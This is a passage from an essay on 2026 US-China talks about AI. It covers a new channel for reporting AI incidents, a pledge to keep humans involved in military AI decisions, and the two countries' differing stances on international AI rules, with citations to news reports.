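The United States and China are the most important test of whether governments with different political values can agree on such prohibitions. Talks earlier in 2026 ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). In September the two countries held their first AI dialogue, even though President Trump was rejecting guardrails in public (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). They agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

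The incident channel is promising because it requires little agreement about values. Two governments that disagree about censorship can both want to know whether a power cut was an accident or an attack. A quick warning about a flaw in one country's models could also help the other check its own. However, the channel does not slow a race or restrain a third country.

In November, after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. Even an officer who has ten seconds to approve each target would count as "involved". A broader agreement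 seems unlikely for now. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that they took opposite positions on international rules that same month.

The two governments agree about what they are competing for. The White House said they had even settled on a common name for it, "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). So the talks test whether rivals with much the same technology can share rules, but reveal little about whether people with different ideas of technology could. That test has barely begun, and the best evidence of success would be a government using the channel to report an accident it could have kept secret.
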